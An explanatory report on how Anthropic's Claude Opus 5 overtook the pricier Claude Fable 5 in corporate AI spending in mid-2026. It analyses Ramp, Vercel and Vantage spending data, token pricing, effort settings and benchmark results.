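# How Claude Opus 5 Overtook Claude Fable 5 in Corporate Spending

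## What was reported, and which models it concerned

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are large language models, AI systems that process and produce text and code. The American company Anthropic released both in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 was the most capable and most expensive model that Anthropic sold to the general public. Opus 5 followed on July 24 at half the price, and within a month businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5.

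Implicator, an AI news site, reported on August 23, 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had overtaken Claude Fable 5 in corporate spending. Its source was a Financial Times article published the same day, which got the claim from Ramp, a payments company that collects spending data from about 70,000 businesses.

### One sentence in the Financial Times

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), published in the Financial Times, was chiefly about Fable 5. More than two months after the model's release, spending on it had levelled off at about 11 percent of what companies paid for Anthropic's tools. This was news because corporate customers had until then usually chosen the most powerful model they could get. Analysts and investors told Hammond that spending had levelled off mainly because of Fable 5's price and because older models could handle most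 business work.

Late in the article, in its only sentence on Opus 5, Hammond cited Ramp and wrote that the model had "surpassed Fable in terms of business spending since its launch". This could mean that Ramp's customers spent more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5 over the whole four weeks since July 24, or that Opus 5 started behind and moved ahead by late August. Hammond gave neither a share nor a dollar amount for Opus 5. If Ramp compared the two models on the same basis as the 11 percent figure, Opus 5's share must have been above 11 percent, but the size of its lead is unknown.

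Ramp's own publications do not give a separate share for Opus 5. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, a letter published in August, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, discussed the slow uptake of Fable 5 at length but did not mention Opus 5. A month later, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, he counted Opus, Fable and OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol together as "frontier models".

In a blog post under the Financial Times headline, Willison (2026) reproduced a Ramp breakdown that put Opus 5 at 3.5 percent of July spending on Anthropic models and Fable 5 at 8.0 percent. Opus 5 was on sale for only the last eight days of July, so the breakdown cannot show what happened in August. Its entries also add up to 63 percent, so its numbers do not correspond to the 11 percent in the Financial Times.

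The claim that Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 therefore rests on one newspaper sentence and on August data that Ramp has not published. But a plain misreading of Ramp's data seems unlikely, because Hammond's article also quoted Kharazian, who said that Fable had underperformed. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

Other outlets reported the story differently. Two days later, Nusca (2026), in *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*, reported the stalled 11 percent in Fortune but not the overtaking. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* described the 11 percent as a share of Anthropic's revenue from enterprise clients, which is a broader claim than the data support, since Ramp sees its own customers' spending and not Anthropic's accounts. Gizmodo also compared Fable 5 with Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, which was the bigger rival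 at the time. Opus 4.8 took 28.0 percent in the July breakdown that Willison reproduced, far more than any other model. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most expensive widely available model when Opus 5 overtook it, but it had never been the company's best-selling model in Ramp's published figures.

### Passing in spending and passing on tests

On launch day, a month before the Financial Times article, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, published by The Next Web, that Opus 5 had passed Fable 5 by another measure. It beat Fable 5 on most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Anthropic made a more modest claim in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, describing a model that "comes close to the frontier intelligence" of Fable 5, ahead of it on some tests and slightly behind on others.

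The August report covers only spending, so neither the Ramp data nor the Financial Times article can show which model was better. Companies can spend more on a model that scores a little lower if it is cheap enough or easier to get, and they can spend less on a model they use more because each use costs less.

### Anthropic's range of models

Anthropic sells its Claude models in classes. Haiku is the cheapest and fastest, Sonnet is for everyday tasks, and Opus is for business work that needs a lot of reasoning. The class above Opus has two names, Fable and Mythos. The number after the name is the version, so Opus 5 is the successor of Opus 4.8.

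According to Anthropic's customer guide, *Claude models explained*, every Claude model can do coding and office work, and the classes differ mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably handle and in price and speed. As a rule of thumb for choosing between the top two classes, the guide recommends Fable to companies whose own tests show Opus struggling, and says that companies for which Opus is already good enough may be better off with it because it is faster and cheaper. Anthropic concedes that the choice may not be clear, since the two can have similar benchmark scores, but suggests that larger models such as Fable tend to be wiser, more creative and better at writing. Buyers will find these qualities hard to measure, which makes it hard to justify paying twice as much for Fable to a finance department.

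Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, Opus 4.8 answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first limited it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions, and the company considered the two versions' performance effectively the same in those sessions.

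Mythos 5 had the same list price as Fable 5, but ordinary companies could not simply buy it. For most businesses in the summer of 2026, Fable 5 was the top of Anthropic's range and Opus 5 was the next model down.

### Tokens, list prices and effort

Businesses that connect their own software to Claude pay by the token, a small piece of text or other data that is often a word or part of a word. Input tokens are what the customer sends, including the question, attached documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model produces, including its reasoning before the answer, the commands it issues to other software, and the text the user sees.

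At launch, Anthropic listed Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, before any discounts. It had listed Fable 5 at twice as much, $10 and $50. The last two rows of the table show the cost of a hypothetical request containing 100,000 tokens of documents, about the length of a novel.

| | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $5 | $10 |
| Output, per million tokens | $25 | $50 |
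| 100,000 tokens in, 10,000 out | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| 100,000 tokens in, 4,000 out | $0.60 | $1.20 |

Fable 5's input and output prices are both twice those of Opus 5. Assuming list prices and a similar balance of input and output, businesses therefore had to put more than twice as many tokens through Opus 5 as through Fable 5 to produce the spending lead in the August report. Opus 5's lead in tokens was thus larger than its lead in spending.

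The ratio of the prices customers actually paid may have differed from two. Large customers can negotiate discounts. Customers also pay less for cache reads, which reuse input the model has already processed. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that a million such tokens cost $0.50 on Opus 5. The price on Fable 5 was evidently $1, since the Free Press Journal reported that a later 75 percent cut brought it to $0.25. This ratio is also two to one, so caching changes the overall ratio only if customers reused more of their input on one model than on the other. Opus 5 also had a fast mode, which ran at about two and a half times the normal speed for twice the base price, so a company that used it paid as much per token as for Fable 5.

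Customers partly control the number of tokens. Claude models have an effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before and while it responds. It has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and both Opus 5 and Fable 5 run at high by default. *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, describes the setting as a signal and not a strict budget. At low effort a model still reasons about a difficult problem, but less than it would at higher levels. On Opus 5 the setting changes the amount of reasoning but does not reliably shorten the visible answer.

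Two companies can therefore put the same question to the same model and get different bills. In the last row of the table, lower effort cuts the output from 10,000 tokens to 4,000. This reduces the cost of Fable 5 to $1.20, but it still costs more than Opus 5 does with the full 10,000, because Fable 5's input alone costs $1. On a single request with a lot of input, no effort setting can make up for the difference in price. But in a longer job, a model is sent much of the same material again at each step, so one that finishes in fewer steps saves input as well as output. Anthropic relies on this when it advises customers to start with the most capable model available to them and adjust the effort from there.

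### The order of events

The two models spent little time on the market side by side before the Financial Times compared them.

- **June 9, 2026:** Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **June 12:** Anthropic withdraws both models from all customers after the US government applies export controls to them.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restores access, a day after the government lifts the controls.
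- **July 24:** Anthropic launches Opus 5 and makes it the default model on Claude Max, one of its subscription plans.
- **August 23:** The Financial Times and Implicator report that Opus 5 has passed Fable 5 in business spending.

The dates of the withdrawal come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The phrase "more than two months after its release" is accurate, but it makes Fable 5's time on sale seem longer than it was. Customers could buy the model on about 56 of the 75 days between its launch and the article. After Fable 5 returned, it had a little over three weeks before Opus 5 launched with similar abilities at half the price. Opus 5 took at most 30 days to overtake it in corporate spending.

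Anthropic has since replaced both models. Fable 5.1 came first, with the same base prices as Fable 5 but cheaper cache reads. Opus 5.5 followed on September 22 at $4 for input and $20 for output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates it level with Fable 5.1 on most work, so the cheaper Opus line had again come close to the more expensive Fable line in performance. By December 2026 the newest flagship was Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists at $8 for input and $40 for output.

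Fable 5.2, the current flagship, still costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, the current Opus. Anthropic's *Models overview* now advises customers who are unsure which to choose to start with Opus 5.5 for most workloads. It recommends Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long-running work by AI agents, or when Opus 5.5 falls short in customers' own tests even at higher effort.

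## How spending by model is measured, and what the figures show

Businesses do not publish what they pay for each AI model, so the available figures come mainly from three companies that see part of the bills or traffic. Ramp processes payments and sells software for managing AI costs, Vercel passes requests from its customers' applications to AI companies, and Vantage tracks what businesses spend on computing. Their estimates of Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's models range from about a tenth to a third. The companies' figures are more consistent on whether Opus 5 overtook it. Ramp's imply that Opus 5 was ahead in the last days of July, and Vantage's show it narrowly ahead in the first half of August.

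### Ramp's two datasets

The larger of Ramp's two datasets consists of its customers' card and bill payments. It covers more than 70,000 American businesses according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and more than 85,000 according to the October edition of the *Ramp AI Index* (Ramp, 2026). Customers upload a receipt or bill after each purchase, and Ramp's software identifies AI products from the merchant's name and the individual lines. Ramp counts a business as an AI adopter in any month in which it paid for an AI product. In July, 43.5 percent of the businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7 percent paid OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

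These are records of payments, so they avoid the main weakness of surveys, which is that the person answering may not know what the company uses. They miss free tools and personal accounts that employees use for work, so Ramp expects its totals to be too low. In *How Ramp data works*, Ramp's economist Kharazian writes that software startups make up less than 10 percent of active customers, who also include dentists' offices, schools and churches. But he concedes that Ramp's customers are larger and faster-growing than the typical American firm and adopt new technology more readily.

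Payment data also arrive late. In August, Ramp reported that the top 1 percent of businesses had spent a median of about $7,400 per employee on AI in July. Its September letter raised this to about $8,000 because more July transactions had come in. The figure for August spending rose more, from $7,205 in the September letter to $8,568 in the October index, although the sample had also grown between the two reports.

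Ramp's records of payments to Anthropic show what each company owed, but Ramp does not use them to divide spending between Opus and Fable. All its figures on individual models come from a second, smaller dataset, collected through Token Spend Management, a product companies use to monitor their AI bills. When a customer connects its accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI or other providers, the product imports the usage and billing records and assigns each cost to a provider and a model. This produces a daily record of model-attributed spending, the money that Ramp can assign to a particular model.

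Ramp cautions that this sample is not representative of all AI spending by its customers, though it finds the results "directionally similar". It does not say how many businesses the sample includes. In his August letter, Kharazian described them as slightly more technical than the usual sample and concluded that actual use of Fable 5 was probably even lower than his figures. That follows if technical companies are more likely to choose the strongest model. But companies that install software to control their token bills may also be unusually careful with money, which would bias the sample towards cheaper models. An outsider cannot tell which effect is larger without knowing the sample's size and make-up.

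Flat monthly subscription fees also can't be sensibly divided between models, because a company pays the same whichever model an employee uses. Heavy use of Opus 5 on Claude Max, where it was the default, would probably add nothing to the model's share of spending in a dataset built on token bills.

### Where the 11 percent came from

In the Financial Times, Hammond attributed Fable 5's 11 percent share to "spending data from 70,000 companies", which is the size of the card and bill dataset. But according to a note in Kharazian's August letter, which gives the share as 11.4 percent, the Fable figures come from the token-management product. The newspaper appears to have combined the size of one sample with a result from the other. Willison did the same in his blog post, where he wrote that Ramp estimates model adoption from the billing data of 70,000 companies.

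Ramp may have made a new calculation for the Financial Times article, which came out after the letter and included a chart of spending by model. But that calculation would also have needed records that name the model, and only Token Spend Management has them. Any finding in Ramp's data that Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 therefore covers only that product's customers.

A small fraction of companies accounts for much of the spending. By Ramp's first estimate for July, the median business spent $11.95 per employee on AI, and the top 1 percent spent more than 600 times as much. A model's share of dollars therefore mostly reflects what the heaviest users chose. A sample of 70,000 companies includes hundreds of these users, so one of them switching models barely changes the shares. In a smaller sample, it could change them noticeably. Kharazian writes that Ramp uses standard statistical methods to keep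 any single business from distorting its results, but he does not explain how it applies them to shares by model.

### Fable 5's share of tokens and dollars

Kharazian's August letter covers roughly the first month after Fable 5 returned to the market. Ramp found that in that time the model accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the dollars. He compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens and 23 percent of its dollars. In July, model-attributed spending on Fable 5 was about 75 percent of that on Sol.

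The two percentages for each model are enough to work out how expensive its tokens were in practice. Fable 5 took 11.4 percent of the dollars with 6 percent of the tokens, and Anthropic's other models took the remaining 88.6 percent with 94 percent. The price of an average Fable token, relative to the average of Anthropic's other tokens, was therefore

(11.4 ÷ 6) ÷ (88.6 ÷ 94) ≈ 2.0

Ramp rounded the 6 percent figure, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.85 to 2.2.

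| Model | Share of maker's tokens | Share of maker's dollars | Price relative to maker's other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6% | 11.4% | about 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 23% | about 0.9 |

Sol was OpenAI's flagship, yet an average Sol token cost buyers slightly less than an average token from OpenAI's other models. Fable 5's ratio is also lower than its list price would suggest. At list prices, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 and five times as much as Sonnet 5. OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5 (batch)* (2026) lists Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Since Anthropic's other tokens came from a mix of Opus and cheaper models, a ratio based on list prices would be above two.

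The most likely explanation is caching. Companies tend to give the strongest models long jobs for AI agents, where much of the input is cheap cache reads that lower the average price. Caching is so closely tied to agents that Ramp (2026) uses cached tokens as a rough measure of how much work agents do. Batch processing may also have contributed. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, lists a batch version of Fable 5 at $5 and $25, half the normal price and the same as the standard price of Opus 5. But Opus 5 is also half price in batches, so batching would narrow the gap only if companies used it more often for Fable 5.

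Caching and discounts greatly reduce the average price customers pay. In late September, the businesses in Ramp's token sample paid Anthropic an average of $0.73 per million tokens, far below Sonnet 5's list price for input. Kharazian's figure of roughly $10 per million tokens for Fable 5 is its list price for new input. His data give the relative price customers paid but not the dollar amount.

His comparison with Sol also implies that businesses in the sample spent about 1.5 times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's, if 11.4 percent of Anthropic's sales equalled 75 percent of Sol's and Sol's were 23 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic would then have about 60 percent of the two companies' combined sales. This helps in interpreting the July table that Willison quoted, which lists percentages without identifying the total they are based on.

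### What the July table measures

Willison introduced the table as Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic models, but its ten entries add up to only 63 percent. If the percentages are shares of all spending on Anthropic's models, the other 37 percent went to models outside the list. If the list shows the ten largest, each of those other models had less than 0.7 percent, the share of the last entry, and it would take more than 50 of them to make up 37 percent, which is more models than Anthropic sells.

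So the percentages are probably shares of a larger total, most likely spending on all AI companies' models. Anthropic's share would then have been about 63 percent in July. The comparison with Sol implies a slightly lower share, because 60 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI earned together is 57 or 58 percent of the whole market if other companies have a few percent. In Ramp's index, Anthropic had 51.3 percent of token spending in late September and 60.5 percent in late October, so 63 percent in July would be plausible.

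The denominator could also be all payments to Anthropic, including subscriptions and other money that Ramp cannot assign to a model. It remains unknown because Ramp's published definitions do not specify it.

On either reading, Fable 5 had 8.0 of the 63 percentage points that went to named Anthropic models, or 12.7 percent. That is close to the 11.4 percent in Kharazian's letter, so most of the apparent conflict between 8 percent and 11 percent disappears when both are shares of spending on Anthropic's models. The remaining difference may come from the dates, since the table covers July and the letter covers "the last month".

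The table also shows that in July businesses were already spending far more on Opus models than on Fable 5, even without Opus 5. The five Opus models on the list add up to 40.8 points, five times Fable 5's share, and Opus 5 contributed only 3.5 of them. It was not yet clear whether Opus 5 would pass Fable 5 on its own.

### When Opus 5 moved ahead

Opus 5 ended July well behind Fable 5 in total spending, but its total covers eight days and Fable 5's covers all 31. Dividing each share by the number of days gives

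- Opus 5: 3.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.44 points per day
- Fable 5: 8.0 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.26 points per day

Average daily spending on Opus 5 was thus already about 1.7 times as high as on Fable 5. This ratio is the same whatever the base of the percentages, as long as both models share it. Opus 5's list price was half that of Fable 5, so if customers used the two models in a similar way, they would have used about 3.4 times as many tokens on Opus 5.

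If total spending was the same every day, Opus 5 accounted for about 13.6 percent of it during its eight days in July, though it is unknown what spending the table's total includes. Weekends do not distort the comparison, because six of those eight days were weekdays, almost exactly the same proportion as in July as a whole.

The calculation is weak because it compares Opus 5's first eight days with Fable 5's average for the month. If spending on Fable 5 rose during July, it was above that average in the last week, and Opus 5's lead was smaller than calculated. For the lead to disappear, 44 percent of July's spending on Fable 5 would have had to fall in those eight days, with daily spending about 2.2 times what it was from July 1 to July 23.

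Such a jump is unlikely. On Vercel's service, Fable 5's daily volume went back to its June level almost as soon as the model returned. Fable 5's users also had a reason to spend less on it in the last week of July, when they could first try a model of similar ability at half the price. Opus 5 was therefore probably ahead of Fable 5 in Ramp's sample within days of its launch.

The July figures favor reading the ambiguous sentence in the Financial Times to mean that Opus 5 earned more than Fable 5 over the whole period since its launch. They do not show that the lead would last, because many companies try a new model in its first week and then go back to what they used before.

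### Vercel's figures for July

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs AI Gateway, a service that forwards developers' requests to the models they choose from different AI companies. Vercel publishes a monthly summary of this traffic. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Fable 5 accounted for 13.2 percent of spending on the gateway in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models together accounted for 65.1 percent.

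Fable 5 therefore accounted for about 20 percent (13.2 ÷ 65.1) of spending on Anthropic's models, almost twice the 11.4 percent in Ramp's letter. Vercel gives no share for Opus 5, but it must have been less than 13.2 percent for the month, since Fable 5 came second. Opus 5 was on sale for only eight days of the month, so daily spending on it could have passed Fable 5's by the end even though its monthly total was lower.

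Ramp imports costs from the providers' billing records, whereas Vercel values every request at the AI company's published list price. A discount that applies equally to all Anthropic models leaves their shares unchanged. But Fable 5's average token appears from Ramp's data to have been cheap relative to its list price, so valuing tokens at list price may raise Fable 5's share.

It is unlikely to raise Fable 5's share of spending from 11 to 20 percent. With 6 percent of Anthropic's tokens, as in Ramp's sample, Fable 5 would reach 20 percent only if each of its tokens cost about four times the average of the others. At list prices, most of the other tokens would have to come from Sonnet or cheaper models. But in the July table, Opus models accounted for about three quarters of the spending that did not go to Fable 5. Much of the gap between Ramp and Vercel must therefore come from differences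 between their customers.

Vercel's customers are developers who run AI inside applications, and coding agents are the largest use on the gateway. These developers can switch to another company's model by changing one line of code. They can send simple tasks to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheapest model processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July, and use Anthropic only for hard ones. This may raise Fable 5's share of Anthropic's sales through the gateway. Anthropic had 65.1 percent of the spending but 29.8 percent of the tokens, and its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's. A company that buys directly from Anthropic may find it more convenient to send easy work to Sonnet or Haiku, which makes Fable 5 a smaller part of its bill.

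Nine in ten of the Vercel teams that used Fable 5 in July had not used it before the June withdrawal. Some of the July spending may have come from companies trying it for the first time, although the total was as high as before the interruption. The model's high share in July does not show how many of these teams kept using it once Opus 5 was available, and the August edition of Vercel's index has no data after July.

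### OpenRouter

OpenRouter ranks models by the tokens that pass through its marketplace. Its page for the batch version of Fable 5 gives prices and test scores but no token volumes, so it doesn't show how the model's usage compares with Opus 5's. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capital investor, used the ranking to argue that most buyers do without the strongest models. He calculated that 84 percent of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored more than 10 percent below the best one available in the same week.

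This figure shows little about Fable 5 because Tunguz's series runs from November 2025 to the week of May 25, 2026, before Fable 5 came out. He also has a snapshot from the week of August 10, when both models were on sale. That week, six models processed about 80 percent of the tokens on the ranking, at an average price of about $0.50 per million, one fortieth of the $20 he gives for Fable 5. But he does not separate Opus 5 from Fable 5 in that week either.

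Tunguz's figure of $20 is twice Kharazian's $10 for the same model because Tunguz averages the prices of input and output tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token, while Kharazian uses the list price of input tokens alone.

Tunguz acknowledges that OpenRouter misses traffic sent directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This gap probably matters more for expensive models than for cheap ones, because a company that spends heavily on one provider has good reason to buy from it directly and negotiate a discount. OpenRouter's figures would then understate the use of both Fable and Opus.

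### August: a second sample with Opus 5 ahead

The best published comparison of the two models in August comes from Vantage, whose software helps companies track their cloud and AI costs. Its *Model index* (2026), updated on August 14, ranks models by their share of spending so far that month. Opus 5 was first with 31.6 percent and Fable 5 second with 28.4 percent. These are shares of all the AI spending Vantage observed, including spending on OpenAI's models and the coding tool Cursor.

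Vantage published its figures nine days before the Financial Times article, and they do not depend on Ramp's data, so they independently support the claim that Opus 5 had passed Fable 5 in business spending. The lead was small, with about 11 percent more spent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Ramp's July table implies a 70 percent lead in Opus 5's first eight days, but two weeks of one sample and eight days of another are not enough to show that the lead was shrinking.

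Vantage also counted 10,570 developers who spent money on Opus 5, more than three times the 3,224 who spent money on Fable 5. Opus 5's lead in total spending was small because the average Fable 5 user spent almost three times as much on Fable 5 as the average Opus 5 user spent on Opus 5. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token, and its average user also put about one and a half times as many tokens through it, assuming a similar mix of input, output and caching.

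The changes in rank since July suggest that Opus 5 grew mainly by replacing its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which had the same list price, and not by taking customers from Fable 5. Opus 5 rose from fifth place to first, while Opus 4.8 fell from first to third, with a 12.4 percent share, and Fable 5 stayed second. Ranks are a crude guide, however, because Fable 5 could have lost a good deal of its share and still come second.

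Vantage does not explain how it collected the data or how many companies the data cover. The six Claude models in its top ten account for 86 percent of all spending in the sample, far more than Anthropic's share at Ramp or Vercel. Several of the other entries belong to Cursor. The sample probably heavily over-represents software developers who use coding agents, which would help explain why Fable 5's share was so high. The last column of the table shows the four estimates on roughly the same basis.

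| Source and period | What the shares are shares of | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp's August letter, about July | Dollars spent on Anthropic's models | not given | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Table quoted by Willison, July | Not stated | 3.5% (eight days) | 8.0% | 12.7% of the ten listed models |
| Vercel, July | All gateway spending, at list prices | not given | 13.2% | 20% |
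| Vantage, August 1 to 14 | All AI spending in the sample | 31.6% | 28.4% | 33% of the six listed models |

The share of spending that goes to Fable 5, the most expensive model, is lowest in Ramp's sample and rises as the customers become more specialized in software. None of these sources weights its customers to match the economy as a whole, so the 11 percent in the Financial Times is best read as the share among one group of Ramp's customers.

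The finding that Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 is more reliable than the exact size of any model's share. Sampling bias towards expensive models affects both models' shares, though not equally. If anything, a sample full of coding agents should favor Fable 5, yet Opus 5 was slightly ahead even in that sample.

### From late August to November

Ramp's later publications do not show whether Opus 5 kept its lead. Its September letter gives only a combined share for frontier models, which can rise or fall without any change in their ranking. The October edition of Ramp's index goes back to reporting shares by company. Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3 percent in the week ending September 25 to 60.5 percent in the week ending October 23, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2 to 35.1 percent. The index does not divide Anthropic's gain between Opus and Fable.

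Customers moving to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 would have reduced spending on both Opus 5 and Fable 5, so even complete October figures could extend the August comparison only if they included the newer models. The evidence that Opus 5 itself was ahead covers about a month, from its launch to the Financial Times article on August 23.

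## How the two models compared on tests

Opus 5 did at least as well as Fable 5 on most of the tests run on both models in the summer of 2026. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, it published 13 scores for each model. Opus 5 scored higher on nine, often by a wide margin, and Fable 5 led on the other four by less than one percentage point each. There is much less evidence about how the models compare on projects that take days, which is the work Anthropic advertised Fable 5 for.

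### The main tests

Most of the scores in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Opus 5. The CursorBench scores come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. These scores are consistent with Anthropic's claim in its launch announcement that Opus 5 came within 0.5 percent of Fable 5's best result.

| Test | What the model must do | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
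|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Science and engineering work through a command line | 43.3% | 33.8% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | Programming inside the coding tool Cursor | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across many apps | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Reports, slides, spreadsheets and other office work | 1861 (rating) | 1747 (rating) |
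| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 30.2% | no score |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions in dozens of subjects | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same questions, with web search and code | 64.7% | 63.9% |

Frontier-Bench has 74 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. A model's score is its average reward over its attempts. On one task, Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part as a 3D model from a drawing it could not view directly. It wrote an image-analysis program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels, and according to Anthropic, no competing model solved the task in five attempts.

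In more ordinary programming the two models were about equal. They were half a point apart on CursorBench. Fable 5 led by 80.0 to 79.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, where models fix problems in real software projects, and by 69.7 to 68.8 percent on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. On APEX-SWE, a similar test run by the training-data company Mercor, Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports a score of 54.7 percent for Opus 5, and its *Fable 5 is back* reports 54.8 percent for Fable 5. Fable 5 had scored about ten points higher in June, before Anthropic added a stricter safety classifier.

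Opus 5 had clearer leads in office work. AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, puts a model in a simulated company with 47 apps and gives it a single instruction. The model must find the right functions in those apps, follow the company's policies and ignore planted distractions. It passes a task only if every required change is correct. Opus 5 passed a quarter of the tasks, about one and a half times as many as Fable 5.

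On OSWorld 2.0, a model has up to 500 actions to complete a task on a live Ubuntu computer. The score is the share of tasks it completes on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

GDPval-AA covers 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares pairs of results without revealing which model produced them, and turns the outcomes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5's lead of 114 points gives it an expected win rate against Fable 5 of

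1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−114/400)) ≈ 66 percent

so Fable 5 would still produce the better work about one time in three.

Opus 5's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays games without being told the rules or the goal and is scored on how efficiently it wins compared with people. Opus 5 beat the previous best of 7.8 percent, set by GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored far above Opus 4.8, which got 1.5 percent. Fable 5 might have done well too, but it has no score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, declined to send its private games to Fable 5 because the model's maker kept all prompts for 30 days. Opus 5 came without that requirement.

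On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 led without tools and Opus 5 led with them, but both leads were smaller than the exam's sampling error, which is about one percentage point for its 2,500 questions. When Artificial Analysis ran the exam itself, both models scored 53 percent.

### One point on the overall index

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put the new model at 61 on the company's Intelligence Index and Fable 5 at 60, both at max effort. This made Opus 5 the top-ranked model, but the company called the two "effectively tied".

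Because the scores of 61 and 60 are rounded, the actual difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points. Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so repeating the tests could change either score a little.

The index also depends on which tests it includes. It combined ten tests in June and nine in July. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on June 9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 60 in late July, and 62 in the figures published on September 1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tighter safeguards may have contributed to the fall, but whatever the cause, Fable 5's score moved by several times the gap between the two models. Opus 5 was still one point ahead in September, at 63, but this adds little confirmation if the July and September editions share most of their results.

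Models with similar averages can also have very different strengths. Opus 5 was well ahead on office work, while Fable 5 knew more facts, as expected of a larger model. On AA-Omniscience, the company's test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 was more willing than Opus 4.8 to answer when it was uncertain, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50 percent. In its own testing, Anthropic also found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Fable 5 could have ranked first on an index that gave more weight to factual recall, so a company that needed a model to answer from memory would have had good reason to ignore the ranking.

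### Effort settings

Most published scores are for max effort, although both models default to high. Few customers would have used max for everyday work, so the scores reflect what the models could do at their limit more than what a typical buyer got.

The setting makes a large difference. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5's rating at low effort was 407 points below its rating at max, which puts it at about 1454, almost 300 points behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives all five ratings for AA-Briefcase, a test built around long office projects, where Fable 5 scored 1574:

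| Effort setting | Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase | Lead over Fable 5's 1574 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 1720 | 146 |
| Xhigh | 1693 | 119 |
| High | 1606 | 32 |
| Medium | 1470 | −104 |
| Low | 1223 | −351 |

At its default setting, Opus 5 was only slightly ahead, and a company that turned it down to medium effort to save money got results below Fable 5's published score. But Fable 5 would presumably also have scored lower at reduced effort, so the last two rows don't compare the models at equal settings. Effort mattered less on AutomationBench, where Opus 5 scored 24 percent at medium and passed more tasks than any other model even at low.

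A higher effort setting did not always raise the score. In Anthropic's own run of Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 scored 44.4 percent at xhigh and about 43 percent at max, a difference the company attributes to noise. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports a similar drop on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. Some published comparisons use each model's best setting, which a customer can find only by trying several.

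### Who ran the tests

Anthropic ran OSWorld 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam itself. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the exam answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the OSWorld tasks that needed a model as grader. Possible bias is a bigger concern when comparing Claude with OpenAI's models than when comparing two Claude models, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its flagship look worse than the cheaper model.

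Opus 5's largest leads come from tests that outside groups ran. Harbor produced the Frontier-Bench scores in the table, Zapier keeps the AutomationBench leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. In Mercor's results, Opus 5 took first place on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, with 43.5 percent.

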